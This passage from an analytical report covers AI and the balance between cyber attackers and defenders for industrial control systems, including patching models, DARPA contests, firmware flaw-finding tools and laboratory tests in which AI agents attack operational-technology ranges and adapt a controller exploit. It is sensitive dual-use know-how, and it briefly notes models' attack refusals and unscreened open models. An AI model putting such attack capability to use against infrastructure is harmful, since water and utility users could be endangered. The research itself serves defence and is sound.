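flaws that the defenders do not know about. With 100 flaws and ten finds each, the attackers have nine usable flaws. With 50 finds each they have 25, with 90 they are back to nine, and with 100 they have none. More effort helps the attackers up to the halfway point and the defenders after it. At low effort, the two sides are unlikely to hit on the same flaws. At high effort, there is little left that the defenders have missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a wall along a border. A wall along half the border is worth much less than half of a complete one, because the enemy can walk around it.

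They treat a better search tool as extra effort, so in this model automation should favour attackers first and defenders later. But if automated tools lead both sides to the same flaws, defenders benefit, which could cancel the attackers' early gain. They expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run, provided defenders can find a large majority of their flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

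The model assumes that nobody adds flaws while the search goes on, which is unrealistic for a browser but quite close to the truth for an old controller whose firmware hardly changes in ten years. It also assumes that the number of flaws found grows in proportion to effort, which fits less well. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, found that twice as many machines running the same fuzzer find the same flaws in half the time, but that each additional flaw found in the same time takes exponentially more machines. They tested two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time.

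Suppose that ten machines find 20 of a program's 100 flaws in a month and that each doubling of machines adds five. Finding 40 in a month would take 160 machines, and finding 60 would take 2,560. Both sides would find the first 20 or 30 quickly and then stall, on the part of the curve where extra effort helps attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that diminishing returns do not change the basic shape of their result, but diminishing returns can put the turning point out of reach. The law describes only one fuzzer, though, and a different kind of tool can find flaws that the fuzzer would practically never have reached, as agents did with the four-year-old timing flaw.

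The most important assumption for industry is that a flaw is closed once a defender finds it, but a flaw in the pumping station stays open until the controller is running the new firmware.

### A worked example with slow patching

The following numbers are an illustration. A system has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds a share *x* of them. Defenders deploy fixes for a share *p* of what they find, in time to stop an attack. This *p* is the fix-deployment rate. Attackers find 100·*x* flaws. The chance that defenders have also found a given one is *x*, and the chance that they have found it and deployed the fix is *p*·*x*. The number of flaws open to attack is therefore

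100·*x*·(1 − *p*·*x*).

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model is the special case *p* = 1. The last two columns of the table show what happens if both sides always find the same flaws, which changes the formula to 100·*x*·(1 − *p*).

| Share each side finds (*x*) | Independent finds, *p* = 0.9 | Independent finds, *p* = 0.3 | Same finds, *p* = 0.9 | Same finds, *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 2 | 14 |
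| 0.5 | 27.5 | 42.5 | 5 | 35 |
| 1 | 10 | 70 | 10 | 70 |

As tools improve for both sides, exposure rises and then falls at *p* = 0.9 but only rises at *p* = 0.3, where perfect tools leave the system with almost four times as many open flaws as it had at the start. The slope of the curve is 100·(1 − 2·*p*·*x*). Since *x* cannot exceed 1, whenever *p* is below one half the slope is positive and better tools for both sides raise exposure. Better searching cannot prevent this, because the defenders already know about the flaws that keep the total high.

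A patching rate above one half is not enough to make the tools worthwhile. With *p* = 0.6, exposure starts to fall only after each side finds 83% of the flaws, and it is still 40 when each finds all of them, more than twice the 17.6 at *x* = 0.2. Perfect tools leave the system better off than it was at a share *x* only if *p* exceeds 1/(1 + *x*). Starting from *x* = 0.2, defenders would have to patch more than 83% of known flaws in time.

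When both sides tend to find the same flaws, exposure is lower at every stage before the last, because defenders no longer waste effort on flaws that attackers would have missed. At *x* = 0.5, the overlap removes 22.5 open flaws if *p* is 0.9, but only 7.5 if *p* is 0.3. So Garfinkel and Dafoe are right that overlap favours defenders, but defenders who patch slowly gain little from it. With complete overlap, exposure also no longer falls at later stages. It rises steadily with *x* at any *p* below 1, because both sides find each new flaw and defenders fix only some of them.

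Real overlap is somewhere in between. The share of attackers' finds that stays open is 1 − *p*·*r*, where *r* is now the chance that defenders have found the same flaw. If we take Herr and colleagues' 12.7% as a rough value for *r*, even defenders who patch 90% of what they find close only about 11% of the flaws that attackers find. At such a low *r*, more searching by both sides mostly helps attackers. Patching makes a large difference only when the two sides find many of the same flaws.

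The formula leaves out publication. If defenders publish everything they find, attackers can also use unpatched flaws they would otherwise have missed. The three values at *p* = 0.3 then become 30, 60 and 70. Publication gives attackers about 11 more open flaws at *x* = 0.2 and 17.5 more at *x* = 0.5, where it does the most harm, but none once they can find every flaw themselves. This is roughly Rescorla's argument, and it suggests that secrecy about unpatchable flaws loses its value once search tools find nearly all of them.

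*p* will not stay constant either as the number of finds grows. Suppose the utility can deploy only 18 fixes. That covers 90% of known flaws at *x* = 0.2, but only 36% at *x* = 0.5 and 18% at *x* = 1. Exposure rises from 16.4 to 41 to 82. This limit overstates exposure for equipment that gets all its fixes in one firmware release, but it is closer to the truth for a plant with equipment from dozens of vendors, each with its own releases and tests.

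Giving the tools to defenders alone always helps in this model. If defenders go from *x* = 0.2 to *x* = 0.5 while attackers stay at 0.2, exposure falls from 16.4 to 11 when *p* = 0.9, but only from 18.8 to 17 when *p* = 0.3. Published work on real rates in industry is patchy, and the right value of *p* differs between a remote-access gateway and the controller behind it.

### How long a flaw stays open

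A count of flaws at a single moment doesn't show how long each one stays open. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models open flaws as a queue, which a flaw joins when somebody finds it and leaves when somebody patches it. In queueing theory, the average number waiting equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait. A plant with five new flaws a month, each open for six months, therefore has an average of 30 open flaws. If AI raises the five to 20, the plant has to cut the wait to six weeks to stay at 30. In the paper's own example, speeding up only the attack side fourfold made the attack surface substantially larger.

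*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) adds that each attacker who uses a flaw tends to attract others, so the number of attackers can grow as long as the flaw stays open. Old flaws may then be more dangerous than new ones, at least until attackers lose interest. In the model, finding flaws and patching them are separate bottlenecks, and a defender has to decide how to divide a budget between them.

AI companies have some influence over the timing too, because they decide who gets a new model first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) models this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond. The AI company moves first and can release a model to everyone at once, give it to defenders some weeks early, or withhold it. Attackers and defenders then race to exploit or fix one to three flaws. An attacker has to either find the flaw and build an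 exploit, or work backwards from a published patch. A defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. Each week, each side tries one step, and the chance of success depends on the model that side is using.

When both sides always had the same model, moving from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in 2026, raised the frequency of attacks by about a quarter but hardly changed the defenders' losses. When defenders had Mythos Preview and attackers had only its predecessor, losses fell by more than a quarter and attacks were slightly less frequent than with GPT-4o. In the main version, with two flaws, the best head start for defenders was 24 weeks.

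The success rates in the paper help explain this. The expected waits for a single flaw add up to about 39 weeks for an attacker with GPT-4o to get a working exploit, and about 35 weeks for a defender with the same model to ship a patch. With Mythos Preview, the attacker needs about seven weeks and the defender about ten, so the attacker now finishes first. The installation period has not shortened, because the model does not affect it.

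Landolt and colleagues set that period at nine weeks, based on a software-industry average of 63 days, and use no industrial data. A plant that installs patches at a yearly shutdown could take most of a year, so a 24-week head start might end before the patch is on the controller. Landolt and colleagues also find that when users install patches slowly, attackers rely more on working backwards from the patch, so shipping a fix early can help attackers target plants that install it late.

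The exact figures deserve little trust because the success rates were not measured. A language model estimated them from test results while playing five kinds of security expert. The penalty for delaying a release was also an assumption, and the best length of the head start depends on it. The more general conclusion, that defenders should get some head start, is more reliable. Some head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the simulations that varied the estimated rates. This conclusion follows from defenders having more steps to complete than attackers, and they have even more in a plant.

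Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, let the defender move first instead. The defender pays for two things, finding flaws before attackers do and repairing the system after a break-in. The attacker sees both and decides whether an attack is worth the effort. It is not worth it once

discovery rate × repair rate ≥ (value of a break-in per unit of time × attacker's search productivity) / cost of attacker effort.

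If AI halves the attacker's cost, the right-hand side doubles, and the defender has to double one of the two rates or raise both by about 41%. A plant that takes ten times as long to recover needs ten times the discovery rate to deter the same attacker. Faster repair can be worth paying for even when it deters no one. In one of the paper's examples, a defender who spent money on both discovery and repair suffered break-ins as often as one who spent it on discovery alone, but the break-ins lasted less than half as long.

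Majumdar and Chavan wrote about flaws in AI systems, such as prompts that get past a chatbot's safeguards, and they assume that repairs work and last. Their result suggests that a utility with unpatchable controllers should spend on detecting intruders and restoring service. But the loss in their model grows with the length of the break-in, whereas an attacker could burst a pipe in the first minute, before any repair can begin.

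### Schneier's exception for industrial equipment

In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, the US cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) expects defenders to gain in the long run. He argues that a patch removes a flaw permanently, while attackers can use a flaw they find only until somebody patches it. If vendors search their code with AI before they ship it, new software should contain few flaws that are easy to find. AI might also learn to write secure code, although it did this badly when he wrote.

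He makes an exception for old software, such as that in connected devices and in the industrial equipment of power grids, refineries and chemical plants. Much device software has no security team, and some can't be patched. He expects attackers to concentrate on such software if defenders can find its flaws but can't reliably fix them. In terms of the worked example, new software can get past the turning point because its *p* is high, but the *p* of old equipment is too low.

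Schneier sorts systems by how easily their flaws can be found, confirmed and patched, according to a June 2026 article by Hwang, a reporter for the Korean outlet DigitalToday. Some flaws are easy for a machine to find, confirm and patch. Others, such as those in web applications that run in the cloud, are hard to find but quick to fix. In large distributed systems, flaws may be easy to spot in the code but hard to confirm in the running service. Industrial equipment and household devices have flaws that are easy to find and hard or impossible to patch. Schneier advises keeping both off the internet, putting strict firewalls in front of them and giving each component only the access it needs.

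The sorting is useful because it separates two things that people often lump together as "AI finds flaws". But it probably overstates how easy it is to find flaws in industrial equipment, because researchers often can't get the firmware, can't run it, or spend their time on false crashes. Schneier counts this among his unknowns. He believes AI tools will soon find flaws in shipped products without the source code, but he does not claim they already do it well. If he is wrong, *x* stays low for controllers and the danger he describes arrives later. His advice also depends on the firewall, which belongs in his group of systems that owners can patch quickly, provided they do so.

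Schneier sounded gloomier in an earlier essay, *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Adkins, Evron and Schneier, 2025). It argued that the balance had long favoured attackers, that AI agents threatened to tip it completely, and that defenders could no longer count on having time to patch after a flaw becomes known. The two essays are compatible if this one describes the next few years and the other describes the period after that. Hwang reports that Schneier expects several years of persistent hacking before new standards take hold. A controller installed in 2026 will still be running old code when the better period begins, because several years is a small part of its working life.

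### Lohn's list

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, doubts that the question has one answer. He collected nine arguments from the literature that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, then asked how AI might change each one. He identified 44 expected effects, some of which help attackers and some defenders, but he calls his assessments preliminary.

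Several of the arguments matter more in a plant than in an office. Defenders decide how their network is built and can watch it, which is a real strength in a plant because its traffic is regular. Among the attackers' advantages, Lohn lists the defenders' bureaucracy and their need for reliability, which is why plants test patches for so long. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar point about AI tools. Defenders in critical sectors hesitate to adopt them because there is no standard way to check their quality, while attackers can use a tool that fails half the time.

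Attackers need only one success, but they also have to get through every layer of defence. These two items on the list both apply to the pumping station. One open flaw is enough to pass the remote-access gateway, but the intruder then has to pass the firewall and reach the workstation. If each of three layers has a 50% chance of containing a flaw the attacker can use, and the chances are independent, the attacker gets through all three 12.5% of the time. If better tools raise each chance to 80%, the figure is 51%. A plant can therefore have hundreds of open flaws and still be fairly safe, but that safety may disappear quickly when flaws in the outer layers become easier to find.

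The main weakness of the models that count flaws is that they treat all flaws as equal, although a flaw in the gateway matters far more than one in a controller that already accepts any command.

### Organisations that lag behind

Garfinkel and Dafoe's result depends on whether defenders increase their effort, but Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that many organisations don't. These "trailing-edge" organisations, as they call them, run old software, have few security staff and are slow to install patches. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 19% had given any staff security training in the past year.

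In their view, this neglect has been partly rational. Attacks used to need skilled people at nearly every step, and there were far fewer skilled attackers than weakly defended organisations. An attacker who could choose among thousands of targets had little reason to attack a small firm. AI lowers the cost of one more attack, so targets that were not worth the trouble become worth attacking. Such an organisation can become less safe even if its equipment has no new flaws and its behaviour does not change. It would also need to do better than today's leading defenders, because attackers will be faster by the time it catches up.

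Small water utilities fit the description well, and they seldom have the staff to run AI search tools on their own equipment. In the worked example they have a low *p*, and they contribute nothing to the defenders' *x*. But the vendor can search the firmware once for all its customers, and Murphy and Stone accept that the security work of large technology companies partly protects the people who use their products. They add that many organisations run software and systems of their own, which nobody else will secure for them. The argument about cost applies best to criminals who want money, because a state that wants to be able to stop a town's water supply was probably never deterred by the cost of an attack.

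It is hard to say how far attackers are ahead overall. Schneier, in *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, admits that he has only ever had a vague answer to who is winning, and welcomes an attempt by Jason Healey and Tarang Jain to collect figures. Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* argues that attackers have had the advantage across the whole internet for decades, because one attacker can hit many targets with the same method. It recommends defences that likewise protect many organisations with one measure. For industrial equipment, a vendor could remove a flaw before the product ships, or an internet provider could block an attack before it reaches any customers, and in either case the town's utility would not have to patch its controller.

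## Experiments on finding flaws in software and device firmware

In the worked example, *x* was the share of a system's flaws that each side finds. Nobody can measure that share in ordinary software, because the total number of flaws is unknown. Researchers can plant flaws and count how many a tool finds, or test the tool on flaws that others have already found. They can also ask experts to check a tool's alerts, which shows how many alerts are correct but not how many flaws the tool missed.

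### The two DARPA contests

DARPA's first contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, ran from 2014 to 2016. Teams built systems that found, exploited and patched flaws without human help. *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes the system that won DARPA's later contest, calls the first one a proof of concept. The programs were simplified and ran on a computer design used only in the contest, so the results showed little about how such systems would perform on real products.

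The AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, used real open-source projects and encouraged teams to use language models. According to *Direction for Detection* (2024), the organisers planted flaws in each project's change history and used sanitizers to confirm that a team's input triggered one. The table combines semifinal results from DARPA (2024) with final results from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

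| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found by the way | 1 | 18 |

In these totals, a flaw counts as found if any of the seven finalists' systems found it, so each system on its own may have found well under 86%. DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws for the final and later corrected the number to 63, which is why some accounts give lower percentages.

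The final lasted about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task, and its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as any one success: proving a flaw, patching it, judging a static analyser's warning correctly, or linking these together in one report. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws. That is more than the cost of finding one flaw, because seven systems repeated each other's work and the money also paid for patches and for work on the real flaws. But $152 is too low, since one flaw can produce several successes. Neither figure includes the wages of the people who built the systems.

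Cen Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) later measured how hard the planted flaws were to find in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. They ran an ordinary fuzzer, with no language model, for up to six hours at each entry point that led to a planted flaw, and combined the results of three runs. It found 34 of the 63 flaws (30 of the 40 in C programs, but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs). Six of the seven finalists each found between 7 and 16 flaws that the fuzzer had missed, 22 in all, probably mostly because of their language models. For 15 of the 22, however, the organisers had told the systems which recent change to the code to examine. Attackers can get a similar hint by comparing a new release with the old one.

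The ranking depended heavily on which systems kept running. The teams in second and third place stopped scoring partway through, probably after a project that needed about a terabyte of disk space. The last-placed system ran out of memory. Cen Zhang and colleagues estimate that a reliable system using only standard methods could have finished in the top three. Several of them were on the winning team, though this conclusion does not favor it.

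Two AI agents also wrote patches, working from an input that triggered each flaw. Many of the patches stopped the crash and passed the project's own tests, but experts who read these rejected 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. Some patches cut off an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without removing its cause. One patch to an image program produced the wrong colours along edges. The systems that came first and second in the contest did better, with 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. A similar error in a controller could change how a plant's pumps behave and still pass the vendor's tests. The plant's own long testing is supposed to catch such errors.

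Cen Zhang and colleagues also counted 25 real flaws in ten projects, more than DARPA had counted, and the systems patched 12 of them. DARPA then paid the finalists to keep searching for flaws in widely used software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects by March 2026.

### Router and camera firmware

The contest systems had source code, which outsiders rarely have for firmware. FirmHive, the system in which agents delegate parts of their task to new agents, works on the compiled files. Xiangrui Zhang and colleagues compared it with two specialised static analysers, Mango and SaTC, on a firmware collection that the makers of both analysers had used in their own tests. FirmHive raised 1,802 alerts, Mango 1,109 and SaTC 644.

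A third of FirmHive's alerts concerned flaws that the other two tools do not look for, such as faults in web pages and scripts. On the kinds of flaw that Mango does look for, FirmHive raised 1,206 alerts, only 9% more than Mango. The researchers checked a sample of 200 FirmHive alerts by hand. They confirmed 142, or 71%, judged 42 to be wrong, and gave no verdict on the other 16. If 71% holds for all the alerts, about 1,280 were real, which is more than the total number Mango raised. At the same rate, about 860 of FirmHive's alerts on the flaws both tools look for would be real, and Mango would match that if 77% of its own alerts were right. FirmHive clearly detects more kinds of flaw, but it may be no better than the older tools at finding the kinds they look for.

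The researchers also checked 100 suspected flaws that FirmHive had dismissed, and 26 were real. They counted a flaw as real if an attacker with a login on the device could use it, so some of these flaws would be useless to someone without one.

FirmHive's advantage over other AI systems was much larger. A general programming agent using the same language model raised about one alert per firmware file, compared with FirmHive's 37. Changing the model made little difference, with between 68% and 73% of alerts correct across four models tested on ten files. How the agents divided the work seems to have mattered more than which model they used, at least among the models of 2024 and 2025. This division of labour requires a lot of computing, since a full search took 2.3 hours per file and the model processed about seven times as much text as in the next most demanding system.

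FirmAgent, which MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) describe in *MJOLNIR*, also looks for flaws in how compiled firmware handles input. A fuzzer first finds where outside data enters, and agents then follow the data and refine test inputs for the flaws they suspect. This method needs firmware that runs.

FirmPilot got web services running in 52% of 10,033 firmware files. Shen and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general coding agent, the same task and time limit. It succeeded with 5% and processed 291 times as much text per file. The researchers counted any readable web response as a success, even a login page.

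Shen and colleagues tested whether the copies were good enough for security work by running an existing router-checking tool on them. The tool reported 408 problems, and manual checks confirmed 193: 163 exposed logins, such as factory passwords that still worked, and 30 publicly known flaws. Fuzzing produced possible crashes in 1,565 of the copies, but nobody has shown how many of these crashes come from flaws in the firmware rather than inaccuracies in the copies.

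### From one collection to another

The success of FirmAE, the older tool that Shen and colleagues used for comparison, depends greatly on the firmware it has to run. It got web services running in 79% of the 1,122 files its makers had collected, less than three percentage points behind FirmPilot. On the larger collection, FirmAE fell to 25%, because its fixed repairs suit the firmware its makers knew. FirmPilot's results also varied by router maker. It succeeded with 81% of the files from EnGenius, but only 28% from Ubiquiti and 13% from AVM.

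Rumman, Islam and Rahman (2026), in *Cross-Corpus Evaluation of Generalizable Vulnerability Detection in IoT Firmware*, looked for a similar effect in trained classifiers. They collected source code from open firmware projects, and three experts checked the labels. They then trained classifiers either on this collection or on one of three others that were less specific to firmware, all cut to the same size, and tested them on firmware code that they had kept back. Their main measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that guesses:

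(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN)]

TP is the number of flawed pieces of code that the classifier flags, and FN is the number it misses. FP is the number of sound pieces that it flags, and TN is the number it does not flag.

The classifier trained on firmware scored 0.58, and those trained on the other collections scored 0.29, 0.39 and 0.44. The firmware classifier was right in 71% of its flags and found 68% of the flawed code, compared with 58% and 63% for the best of the others. Training first on the collections of general code and then on firmware raised the score to 0.69, and a vote among five such models raised it to 0.73.

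However, the test code came from the same collection as the firmware training examples. The study therefore shows that firmware examples help with firmware, but not how well a classifier trained on one firmware collection would do on a collection assembled by someone else. The closest test used flaws published after the models' training had ended, and the score was 0.65. Renaming the variables and functions in the test code lowered the best score from 0.73 to 0.63, even though it doesn't change how the code works. The models were therefore relying partly on names, which compiled firmware usually lacks.

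The test set also had a much higher share of flawed code than real software does. The published figures imply that more than a quarter of the code was flawed and that the 0.58 classifier flagged about one sound piece in ten. In the earlier example of a program with 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, that classifier would find seven flaws and raise about a thousand false alarms. The five models voting together, set to flag only one sound piece in 200, would find about eight flaws with 50 false alarms, which a reviewer could work through. Rumman and colleagues also tried 40 of their detections on real hardware and confirmed that 29 were exploitable. They do not report the size of the test set, so it is hard to know how much of the difference between two scores is due to chance.

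### Security chips

MacDonald and colleagues tested their system, Mjolnir, mainly on firmware for chips that check, when a computer starts, whether its firmware is genuine. The maker cannot change the part of this code that is built into the chip, so it has to find any flaws there before production. Mjolnir's agents had the source code, a summary of the project's design and a short list of threats. Some agents proposed flaws, others tried to refute them, and another wrote a test for each flaw that survived. The baseline was a single agent that used the same language model.

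The maintainers of Caliptra, an open design for data-centre chips, judged the findings in one part of the design without knowing which system had produced them. All 24 of Mjolnir's findings from three runs with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, were real. For four versions of the single agent, between 67% and 79% of findings were real.

A second test used 34 flaws that Caliptra's developers had fixed after the models' training ended.

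| Of 34 known flaws | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Found by Mjolnir's searching agents | 18 | 19 |
| Then dismissed by its reviewing agents | 8 | 2 |
| Reported by Mjolnir | 10 | 17 |
| Reported by the best single agent | 7 | 12 |

Mjolnir reported 70% more of the flaws with the second model, although its searching agents had found only one more. Almost all the improvement came from dismissing fewer real flaws. It still missed half of the flaws, and a manufacturer that relied on one scan would have shipped products with those flaws.

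Maintainers also confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security flaws. This total covers several runs and counts some flaws more than once. For example, the 24 findings from Gemini 3.8 Flash concerned 16 separate issues.

The difference in cost complicates the comparison with the single agent. One Mjolnir run on this part of Caliptra cost about $180 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, while one single-agent run with the same model cost $3.50 to $4.60. For the same money, the single agent could have run about forty times. Repetition matters a great deal, because 16 of the 25 issues found in five Mjolnir runs turned up in only one run. Forty single-agent runs would probably have found more flaws than one, but with many more false alarms to sort through.

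The maintainers also disagreed about what counts as a flaw. When two of them judged the same finding, they agreed only 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. One tended to count any missing safeguard, while another asked whether an attacker could use the weakness by itself. MacDonald and colleagues settled the 26 disputes themselves and judged 20 of the findings real. Without the disputed findings, Mjolnir still gets 18 out of 18, against 82% for the best single agent, so its lead does not depend on those decisions.

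### What people still had to do

Somebody who knows the chip has to write Mjolnir's list of threats, which is at most 90 lines long and might well take only an afternoon. Without the list, the share of Mjolnir's findings that were real fell from 100% to 76%. This is one of the few experiments that measure what a person's knowledge adds.

Bajaj and colleagues' October 2026 field study describes the human work on firmware in more detail, but it has no comparison group and doesn't count hours. When the researchers only asked an agent to point out flaws, it mostly guessed. It did better when they made it start from the open-source code in the device and test each suspicion. In the Bluetooth case, the agent withdrew its report only after the device's own traffic disproved it. An agent can plan such a test, but people had to operate the equipment by hand while the agent loaded software onto it.

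Checking automated results can cost more than producing them. In the patching experiment after the DARPA contest, the two agents used about $120 and $220 worth of language-model time, and reviewing each agent's patches took a person-week.

### Why scores come out too high

A language model may have read about a test flaw during training, in an advisory, a patch or a researcher's blog, and can then recall the flaw instead of finding it. Suppose that 20 of 60 test flaws have leaked, and that a tool recalls all of those and finds 40% of the rest. It scores 36 out of 60, or 60%, but on a new product it would find 40%. FirmHive faces this risk because earlier studies had used the same firmware and labelled its flaws. MacDonald and colleagues guarded against leaks by choosing flaws fixed after the training cutoff, hiding the project's later history and cutting off the agents' web access. Published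 cutoff dates are approximate, but the single agent used the same models, so any remaining leak would have helped both sides of the comparison.

DARPA mostly used newly written flaws because these can't have leaked beforehand. But planted flaws can contain giveaways. Some in the final were back doors marked with the word "flag", so a patching agent only had to delete them. Organisers also tend to plant flaws that a machine can confirm, usually by a crash. Of the 34 real Caliptra flaws, 15 involved missing permission checks, weak checks of identity or signatures, or timing errors, all of which may not cause a crash. A high score on planted memory errors is therefore weak evidence that a tool would notice a controller that accepts a new program without a password.

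Counting unconfirmed alerts favours the tool that reports the most. A tool can double its count by reporting the same flaw at two places in the code, or by lowering its standard of evidence. Checking a random sample corrects for false alarms. The checkers also have to merge duplicates and review the suspicions the tool dismissed, as Xiangrui Zhang and colleagues did for 100 of FirmHive's.

A fair test would use real flaws that became public after the model's training, in products that the tool's makers had not worked with. It would give each tool the same budget, run it several times, and count separate flaws. Experts would first agree on what counts as a flaw, then judge the findings without knowing where they came from. The Mjolnir study comes closest, but its budgets were unequal, it ran each system only once per model on the known flaws, and its researchers chose the projects. Its results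 of 10 and 17 out of 34 are still the best estimates here of what a careful search finds in firmware. They are far below the 86% from the DARPA final, which pooled seven systems and used flaws that were often easier.

### From home routers to industrial controllers

None of the products named in these experiments is an industrial controller. The results apply best to equipment built like a home router, with Linux, a web page for its settings and hundreds of separate files. Many remote-access gateways and industrial mobile routers are built this way, so progress in finding flaws in router firmware matters to a plant even if no tool ever analyzes its PLCs.

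A small controller may have no Linux, no web page and no separate files. FirmHive and FirmPilot both depend on such features, since FirmHive's agents start by looking through folders and FirmPilot counts a web response as success. The DARPA final might have given some evidence about smaller devices. The organisers had included FreeRTOS, an operating system for such devices, and lwIP, a network library that many of them use, but scored neither project because nobody had written the harnesses that the fuzzers needed. Afterwards Trail of Bits, the company that came second, had to build an entirely new system to analyse firmware from medical devices, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

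Success rates also varied between router makers, with AVM's files running a sixth as often as EnGenius's. Given such a large difference between two companies that sell similar devices, the rate for routers is a poor guide to the rate for PLCs, and is more likely to overestimate it than underestimate it.

The Mjolnir results may be a better guide to what a controller's manufacturer could do. The manufacturer has the source code and design documents, its engineers can write the list of threats, and, unlike most outsiders, it has a test bench full of the actual device. An attacker with only a firmware file would be closer to FirmHive's position, or would have to make the firmware run first. For controllers, the defenders' *x* could therefore be well above the attackers', provided that manufacturers run the tools. Theori, which came third in the DARPA contest, had signed agreements with fewer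 than five critical-infrastructure organisations to search for flaws when Cybersecurity Dive spoke to it.

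## Laboratory attacks on industrial equipment with AI help

To harm the pumping station, an attacker has to reach the controller, get it to accept commands, and know which change to the pumps will do damage. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested AI agents on parts of this task in laboratories. Some agents moved equipment within minutes, while others never got a valid reading from a controller. The groups started their agents at different points and gave them different amounts of help, so a step that counts as a success in one test may already have been done for the agent in another.

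### Crossing from the office to the plant

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built two cyber ranges, which are practice networks for rehearsing attacks. One imitates a company's network, and a complete attack on it takes 32 steps. The other, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system, and a complete attack on it takes seven. The model being tested starts with access to the network and works without human help. Neither range has active defenders, so nobody responds to alarms or disconnects a machine the model has taken over.

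AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. On Cooling Tower, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and the best run completed three. Older models could not reliably complete any. Across the two ranges, letting models process up to 100 million tokens (pieces of words) instead of 10 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of the gains levelling off. An attacker can raise this limit by spending more money, without any extra skill.

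In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also failed to finish Cooling Tower. Some of the failures came in the range's office-network steps, so they are weak evidence of how the models would have handled the control equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It finished the company network in six of ten. With only ten attempts, the true success rate for Cooling Tower could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

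The jump from one or two steps to the whole range in a few months looks abrupt partly because a model has to pass every step to finish, just as an intruder has to pass every layer of defence. If a model passes each of the seven steps with the same probability *q*, it finishes the range with probability *q*⁷. At *q* = 0.57, a model would complete about 1.3 steps on average, as the models of early 2026 did, and would finish the range in 2% of attempts. It would finish in 30% of attempts at *q* = 0.84 and in 70% at *q* = 0.95.

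Booz Allen, a US consulting firm and government contractor, reported much stronger results in October 2026. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in the firm's isolated OT laboratory, and adapted when something blocked them. Starting from a break-in at the edge of the network, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. They also moved a robot arm, according to a Japanese report, *AIエージェント、工場の制御システムへ約16分で到達* (三村, 2026).

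Press accounts disagree about what happened in those 16 minutes. Townsend reports that the models reached the control network in that time, while 三村 reports that they acted inside it. The summary by Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, includes moving physical equipment. Even in Townsend's version, which claims the least, a utility that checks its security alerts once a day would be far too late to stop such an intruder.

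A perfect score also means that the scenarios were too easy to find the models' limit, and it doesn't show how much safer a plant with better defences is. Connections that the operators' supervisory software has already authenticated, one of the dangers on 三村's list, are a risk at well-run plants too. If an intruder takes over the computer that runs this software, the controllers may accept its commands as genuine. Even signing the commands doesn't help much in that case.

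Booz Allen also ranks AI models by their ability to attack ordinary computer networks. In the October edition, Booz Allen (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 gained full administrative control of the test network in every attempt in both scenarios. The firm checked this against network traffic and security logs instead of relying on the model's own account. AISI used a different network, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the office-network steps that stopped some models in the spring may not stop the newer ones.

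Every US company whose model Booz Allen tested restricts the use of its models for attacks, through refusals, screening or special authorisation. Some models refused to attack when Booz Allen lacked a privileged account, though models that refuse may still help to find flaws in compiled software. GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model that people can run on their own computers, has no such screening. It scored 70 for carrying out attacks, against 86 for the best US model. The previous best score for a Chinese model was 47.

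### Adapting an exploit to a second controller

An exploit for one controller usually fails on another with the same flawed component, because the firmware arranges its code and memory differently. Forescout tested how much an AI model could help with this problem, and Jones (2026) covered its report on 1 September 2026 in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*. Jones notes that water utilities, among others, use such controllers.

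Forescout's researchers had a working exploit for one controller made by WAGO, based on a flaw they had found in earlier research. They gave Claude the exploit, the firmware of another WAGO model, analysis tools and a physical controller to test on. Claude had no source code and no debugger, a tool that shows what a processor is doing while a program runs.

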